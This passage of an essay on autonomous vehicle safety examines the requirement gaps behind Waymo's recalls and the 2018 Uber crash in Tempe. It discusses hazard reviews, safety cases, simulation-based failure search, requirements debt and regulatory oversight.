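Waymo issued another recall in May 2026, after an empty car on a road with a 40 mph limit detected flood water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, and kept going. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping on faster roads. The cars were evidently meant to be careful around water, but they apparently had no limit that reliably made them stop on those roads. Waymo's first response was to keep its cars away from places likely to flood.

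Waymo's freeway problems continued after the June remedy. In November 2026, California barred its cars from freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reported that three cars had driven into construction zones near Burlingame on separate occasions, and that another had tried to get past a police car that was deliberately slowing traffic. Days later, Waymo issued two more recalls, one of them because its cars had entered closed freeway lanes 11 times. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reported that the company had no final remedy and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime.

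The other recall was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police directed traffic by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The Cruise car and several of the cars at school buses had similarly stopped when they should have, but then moved too soon. Uber's car failed to stop in the first place. Engineers can more easily specify when a car must stop, because a flashing light, a raised hand or an impact can trigger the rule. To specify when it may move again, they have to decide what evidence is enough to show that the danger has passed.

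## Ways to find unstated requirements before a crash

After a crash, almost any missing rule looks obvious. Anyone who knows how Herzberg died can write "expect people to cross away from crosswalks", but before her death that was one of countless rules that Uber's engineers could have written. People also cross roads in wheelchairs, while moving furniture, and on their hands and knees. No developer can write a rule for every case, so it may seem unfair to blame Uber for lacking the one that mattered here.

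A fairer test of whether a gap was foreseeable is whether people could have found it in an ordinary hazard review, using only what Uber knew in March 2018. In a hazard review, people go through a system part by part and ask how each part could lead to harm.

| Gap | What Uber already knew | Question for a review |
|---|---|---|
| The operator might not be watching | 18 operators had broken the phone rule, and the second person had left the car | What happens if the operator looks away for five seconds? |
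| No crossing goal away from a crosswalk | Operators trained for jaywalkers and routinely met them | What does the software predict for somebody in the road far from a crosswalk? |
| No hard braking in an unavoidable crash | Its own engineers had restricted hard braking | Who brakes if the operator does not? |
| Volvo's emergency braking off | Uber and Volvo had arranged for it to switch off | Which of its functions does the ADS replace? |
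| Track history lost when the class changed | How its own prediction software worked | What happens to the predicted path when the class changes? |
| A person pushing a bicycle not recognised | Nothing specific in the public record | What happens if the software gives a person the wrong class? |

Removing the second operator is the clearest case. Taking away a safeguard is an obvious time for a review, and the reviewers only need to list what the second operator did and ask who will do it now. Robbie Miller's email shows that at least one person at Uber had seen the problem. Reviewers could also ask the questions about crosswalks and braking without special knowledge of how the software recognises objects.

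The loss of tracking history would have been harder to find, because the review would have needed someone who knew the prediction software. The hindsight objection is strongest for the bicycle. Reviewers might never have thought of a person pushing a bicycle, but they could have found the same weakness by asking what would happen if the system misclassified an object.

### Reviewing stages instead of objects

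The stages of Uber's system can all be listed, unlike the things that can appear on a road. The ADS detected an object, tracked it, classified it, assigned it a goal, predicted its path and planned the car's own movement. A separate routine handled emergencies, and the operator was the backup. For each of these eight stages, reviewers can ask what happens if the result is missing, wrong, late or unstable. A team could get through the resulting 32 questions in a few days. Chemical engineers have long used a similar short list of prompts in hazard reviews.

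Several of the 32 match failures in the Tempe crash. If an object's class is unstable, the software loses its track history. If the class is wrong, the software can predict that a person on foot will travel along the lane like a cyclist. If the ADS recognises an emergency late, it waits a second and then does not brake hard. If the operator does not respond, nobody brakes.

"Unstable" is the most suspect of the four prompts, because anyone who has read about the crash will think of including it. A review without that prompt might have missed the lost track history. Reviewers can also ask a good question and accept a bad answer. Uber's engineers could have answered many of the 32 questions with "the operator will deal with it", and each answer might have sounded reasonable on its own. A reviewer who counted those answers would have seen how much depended on one person.

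It is harder to say whether Uber would have acted on a review's findings. Reviews also identify hazards that never hurt anybody, and Uber has not published the concerns that never led to harm, so nobody outside the company can tell how clearly the important ones would have stood out.

In his statement attached to the NTSB report, Bruce Landsberg called the crash "predictable and avoidable". He wrote this twenty months afterwards, so his judgment alone doesn't rule out hindsight bias. The statistics he cites are better evidence. Nearly 75% of pedestrian deaths happen in the dark and over 70% happen between intersections. Herzberg's death fit both patterns, which national figures had shown well before 2018.

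### Who was responsible for safety at Uber

Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees at the time of the crash, but no safety department and no manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads. The head of operations also served as safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The division had a list of core values, but no formal safety plan that assigned people responsibility for specific risks.

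This helps explain why nobody seems to have considered the limits on hard braking together with the move to a single operator. Engineers decided to limit braking, while Uber described the move to one operator as an operational decision. So the person responsible for judging whether that move was safe also ran operations, which had a reason to want it.

Uber's written policy required drug tests before employment, at random and after a crash. The Tempe operator never had one, even after the crash, although her supervisor came to the scene. The NTSB found no sign that she was impaired, so the missing tests did not contribute to Herzberg's death. Still, the division had stated this requirement clearly and not met it, so a review that only produced more written policies might have changed little.

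After the crash, Uber set up a safety department under a manager with long experience in safety. It moved operator training and operational safety out of the operations department and made both independent of the teams that developed and tested the software. Any employee could now report a concern and ask the company to suspend testing, much as Miller had proposed for junior staff.

Uber also began to build a safety management system, a company-wide process for finding risks, controlling them and checking that the controls work. The NTSB recommended that Uber complete the system, which Uber expected to do by 2024. Well before then, it sold its self-driving division to Aurora, another developer of self-driving vehicles.

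### Writing the safety argument down

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its authors start with a broad claim and divide it into narrower ones until each is narrow enough for evidence to support. They also record what each step assumes. Part of a safety case for the Tempe tests might have looked like this:

- If a pedestrian is in the car's path, the ADS or the operator will brake in time.
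  - The ADS will brake in time for most pedestrians.
  - When it does not, the operator will.
    - She is watching the road.
    - She can tell that the ADS is not going to brake.
    - She has enough time left to stop.

To complete this, Uber would have needed evidence for each of the last three claims. Its evidence that the operator was watching was a ban on phones, which it knew some operators broke. It had little evidence that she could tell what the ADS was about to do, since the car gave no alert when it began its one-second wait. The claim about time was also weak, because by the time the ADS declared an emergency, a person would usually struggle to prevent the collision too.

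A safety case diagram puts facts that different departments already have under the claim that depends on them, which makes missing or contrary evidence harder to overlook. It helps less with an assumption that nobody has noticed, because that assumption will be missing from the diagram too. A company that has already decided to test can also write its safety case to fit the decision.

### Uber's framework and its critics

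Uber published a safety case framework on 16 July 2019, sixteen months after the crash. According to Quartz, it started from the claim that the company's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and set out the steps needed to support that claim. The framework covered hardware, software, testing, simulation and the training of people. Uber hoped other developers would adopt it, and the self-driving division's chief of staff acknowledged that the first version was "imperfect".

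Martyn Thomas, a British specialist in safety-critical software, criticized Uber's safety case framework on a mailing list for safety engineers. In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, Thomas (2019) wrote that Uber had published goals without coming close to addressing the hard questions. He said it had not specified how safe was safe enough, or what evidence would show with very high confidence that a car was that safe. He wanted Uber to work out one of the hardest goals, such as cybersecurity, in enough detail to show how the company would meet it.

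Uber knew these questions were open. Three weeks before the framework came out, Kenner (2019), Uber's director of product safety engineering, listed "Defining How Safe is Safe" and identifying requirements for AI among the industry's challenges in a presentation at the *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*. The framework also left the evidence open on purpose, so that engineering teams could choose their own.

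That flexibility is reasonable in a template, but it allows the kind of gap that mattered in Tempe. Aurora later published a framework with the same main claim and five supporting claims, labeled proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. A pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk would presumably come under "proficient". A team could support that claim with thousands of successful tests, all at crosswalks, and the argument's structure would look complete. The team would find the omission only if a rule specified what the tests must include.

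Thomas also asked why Uber had not started from the processes used by companies such as Airbus, Siemens and Boeing. The advice is sound, since these companies have decades of experience that Uber lacked. But Boeing's processes did not prevent the two 737 Max crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019.

In the same discussion, Michael Jackson, a computer scientist known for his work on requirements, made a criticism that applies even more directly to Tempe (Jackson, 2019). He argued that any design relies on assumptions about its surroundings, and that engineers must state them and assess the risk that they do not hold. Human drivers cope with many environments, but a self-driving car will probably cope with only some of them. Unless the developer states which ones, Jackson wrote, announcements like Uber's "have little meaning". His example of a well-defined environment was a gated retirement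 community where low-speed automated taxis shared the roads only with pedestrians and golf buggies.

Uber's operating conditions for Tempe described where and when the car could drive, but not how the people around it would behave. A description of that behavior should have included pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, a goal the software did not consider.

### A complete safety case for a small braking system

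In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), Borg, Henriksson and colleagues did what Thomas had asked for, on a much smaller scale. SMIRK is an automatic emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a driving simulator. Its developers published the software with a complete safety case for its machine-learning component, so anyone can inspect both.

They followed a process called AMLAS, from the University of York, which produces 34 pieces of documentation in six stages:

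1. Engineers define which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component has to help meet.
2. They turn those into requirements for the component itself.
3. They derive requirements for the data, then collect separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification.
4. They train the model and check it on the internal test data.
5. They verify it on data that had no influence on the training.
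6. They install it in the whole system and test that.

Each stage after the scoping ends with its own argument, and together these make up the safety case for the component.

The Tempe crash can illustrate this, using rough figures rather than SMIRK's. Suppose a car travelling at 45 mph must be able to stop for a pedestrian without emergency braking, which takes about 43 metres by the earlier estimate. If the software also needs a second to recognise her and predict her path, the car covers another 20 metres, so the recognition component must detect her from at least 63 metres away. If the car drives at night on routes where people push bicycles, the data must include people pushing bicycles in the dark at 63 metres or more.

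The engineers also have to decide how many such examples they need. If a model finds every one of *n* independent test cases, they can be 95% confident that its true miss rate is below *p* when:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes about 300 independent cases with no misses. With only 20 people pushing bicycles in the test set, a perfect score would show only that the miss rate is below about 14%. Successive images of the same person do not count as independent cases, so 300 images may not be enough. A developer who did this calculation would have to count the examples, and would find out if there were none.

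Causal diagrams can help with the same step. An engineer draws arrows from everything that affects recognition, such as darkness, distance, clothing and a bicycle in front of the legs, and looks for conditions that tend to occur together in the data. If nearly all the people pushing bicycles appear by day and close to the car, the model may have learned little about them at night, even if the data set has plenty of night scenes and plenty of bicycles.

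### What SMIRK taught its developers

Borg and colleagues call SMIRK's operational design domain "minimalistic", but the safety case was still large. They consider three lessons from it particularly important.

A simulator is a poor source of negative examples, the images from which a model learns what is not a pedestrian. A simulated street contains only the objects that somebody has modelled, so it may lack the litter bins, statues and washing on a line found on real streets. SMIRK's results are therefore weaker evidence about false alarms on real roads, which were what worried Uber's engineers.

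The developers also found evaluating object detectors so unintuitive that a project team needs training in it. Their remaining lesson is about the formula a team uses to choose between trained models. Suppose model A misses two pedestrians in 100 and raises one false alarm per 1,000 images, while model B misses one pedestrian and raises three false alarms. The team scores each model by adding the misses to the false alarms multiplied by a weight *w*, and picks the lower score. A scores 2 + *w* and B scores 1 + 3*w*, so the team will choose B if *w* is below 0.5 and A if it is above. Whoever sets the weight decides how many false alarms a missed pedestrian is worth, and that decision is an unstated requirement unless the team has discussed it.

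Bicycles are a good test of how a pedestrian braking system defines its limits. Suppose its operating conditions include pedestrians but exclude bicycles. A person pushing a bicycle is within those conditions, because the usual labelling rules count her as a pedestrian, but her bicycle is not. Two engineers could read the same document and disagree about whether the car has to brake for her.

SMIRK includes a check for inputs unlike its training data, a sensible precaution against false alarms. In a system trained without bicycles, such a check could flag a person pushing one as unfamiliar. If the car does not brake for unfamiliar objects, the check would then suppress a correct detection. Every claim in the safety case could still be true, because none of them covered bicycles. This omission is acceptable in a simulator, where the developers decide who appears on the road. On a public street,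 they would have to keep the car from driving where people push bicycles, which they have no practical way to do.

### Using failures to revise the requirements

Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, start from the view that nobody can specify a learned system completely in advance. Their framework, REAL, uses failures in simulation to find what the specification left out. It builds on a relation from earlier work by Jackson and Pamela Zave:

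D, S ⊨ R

Here D is what engineers assume about the surroundings, S is what the machine does, and R is what people need from it. The relation holds if the machine's behaviour meets the need whenever the assumptions are true. In a simplified version of the Tempe case, R is that the car does not hit pedestrians, and D includes the assumption that people cross at crosswalks. S may satisfy R under that assumption but fail when somebody crosses elsewhere.

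REAL searches for such failures automatically. Engineers write a grammar, a set of rules for combining a road user, an environment and a behaviour into a scenario. An evolutionary algorithm generates scenarios from the grammar, a simulator runs them, and the engineers group the failures to find the condition behind each group. They can then change the machine, make the requirement more precise, or state more clearly where the system may operate. Uber made all three kinds of correction after the crash. It added a crossing goal to the software, required the car to brake even when it could only soften a crash, and limited testing to a one-mile loop at low speed.

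Bennaceur and colleagues tried the method on a pedestrian detector and a simple braking controller in the CARLA driving simulator, varying the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction. In some scenarios, the car failed to brake properly for children (who look small from a distance), for people crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. The left-to-right failures are the most interesting, because few engineers would think to write a requirement that the direction of crossing must not matter.

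REAL discards failures that lie outside the intended operating conditions, since there is little to learn from a car that fails in impossible circumstances. Whoever writes this filter could repeat Uber's mistake. An engineer who believes that pedestrians cross only at crosswalks could exclude every other crossing as unrealistic, and the search would then discard its most important result. A developer who uses such a filter should have people outside the project review what it rejects.

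The search also covers only what the grammar contains. Bennaceur and colleagues do not claim to find every failure, and they expect to extend the grammar as they learn more. The published tools already allow for pets and for people running. Someone would have to add a person pushing a bicycle to the grammar before the search could find a problem involving one, so the method reduces the need for imagination but does not remove it. It is better at finding dangerous combinations of known conditions than conditions nobody has listed.

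### Requirements that fall behind the software

Written requirements can also become incomplete as the software changes. Saeeda and Abraham (2026) studied this in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewing 16 people for about an hour each between March and June 2025. Thirteen worked in industry, at companies including Volvo and Cruise, and three were researchers. Saeeda and Abraham coded more than 800 passages from the interviews and grouped them into themes.

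"Requirements debt" refers to incomplete, ambiguous or outdated requirements that a team leaves for later, with consequences that grow as the system develops. One form, implicit requirements debt, is close to the problem of unstated requirements. When engineers add a new ability, such as predicting where a road user is going, people start to rely on it. They expect the prediction to be accurate over a certain time, to come with a realistic level of confidence, and to arrive soon enough for the car to react. Unless someone adds these expectations to the written requirements, nobody writes tests for them.

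Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a change to its prediction software. A practical safeguard would be to review every requirement that depends on a prediction whenever that software changes. Formal checks on perception can automate part of this review once someone has written them.

The study tested no system and did not measure how often requirements debt causes failures. Its interviewees mostly worked in or around the Swedish car industry, and people who agree to an interview about changing requirements may be more troubled by them than their colleagues. The study gives a plausible account of how gaps arise in companies with experienced engineers, but it cannot show whether any particular way of keeping requirements up to date would prevent a crash.

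### Review by outsiders

All these methods depend on a developer's willingness to look for its own mistakes, and the NTSB wanted someone outside the company to look as well. In 2017, NHTSA had invited developers to publish self-assessments covering 12 areas of safety, but it neither required nor evaluated them. By the time of the NTSB's report, 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had given 62 companies permission to test.

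The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require a self-assessment from anyone testing an automated driving system on public roads and check whether each plan had adequate safeguards, including operator monitoring. It also recommended that Arizona require testers to apply for a permit with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and have a group of experts evaluate each application before approving it. Uber had not needed to submit anything to the state to test in Tempe with an operator on board.

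NHTSA (2020) declined to make the reports compulsory, saying that developers had not agreed on how to evaluate such information from a safety point of view and that the voluntary approach was the quickest way to improve transparency and safety. It promised to reconsider when there was more agreement, and asked the NTSB to record its response as acceptable.

The regulator had a reasonable argument about software. The NTSB acknowledged that a standard measure of how well a car perceives its surroundings is difficult to devise. A bad measure can also do harm. California requires companies to report how often their systems disengage, and critics have pointed out that a developer could improve its figures by letting the software keep driving when it should hand over control. But even without an agreed measure, a reviewer can ask whether anybody watches the videos of the operators, and that question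 alone would have exposed one of Uber's worst weaknesses.

Pennsylvania's experience suggests that outside reviewers find useful questions to ask. The state introduced a voluntary permit after the Tempe crash, and all six companies testing there applied. None was approved immediately, because the state asked each for more documents or explanations. It is not known whether the answers made testing safer. A reviewer who sees only a summary is also unlikely to discover a detail as deep in the software as a discarded track history.

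The NTSB's *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* again included risk management for road tests among eight basic safety issues. In later comments on automated commercial vehicles, the NTSB attached a list of its recommendations that still required action from the Department of Transportation and others.

A 2020 recommendation, still on NHTSA's list of open items, asks the agency to evaluate school bus operations when it examines the self-assessments of automated driving systems. Outsiders had identified the right subject five years before Waymo's cars began to pass stopped school buses illegally. A review in 2020 could not have found a fault that came with a 2025 software release, but it could have made Waymo show how it would test for such faults after each release.

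NHTSA does not appear to have adopted either of the Tempe recommendations by late 2026, though their formal status is unclear. It is planning a different kind of rule, according to OMB, the White House budget office, and would first ask for public comment on how to assess automated driving. NHTSA eventually expects to identify behaviours that a car must demonstrate in objective, repeatable tests. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the government was developing requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road.

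Such tests could make some unstated requirements explicit for the whole industry, including how a car should respond to someone crossing away from a crosswalk. They might not cover how a company supervises its operators while the software is unfinished, which was the NTSB's main concern after Tempe. Business partners may provide some of that scrutiny instead. Uber now offers rides in other companies' automated vehicles, and its *2025 Safety Guidelines for Autonomous Mobility and Delivery Providers* (2025) set out a framework for assessing those companies, beginning with the safety of the organisation.
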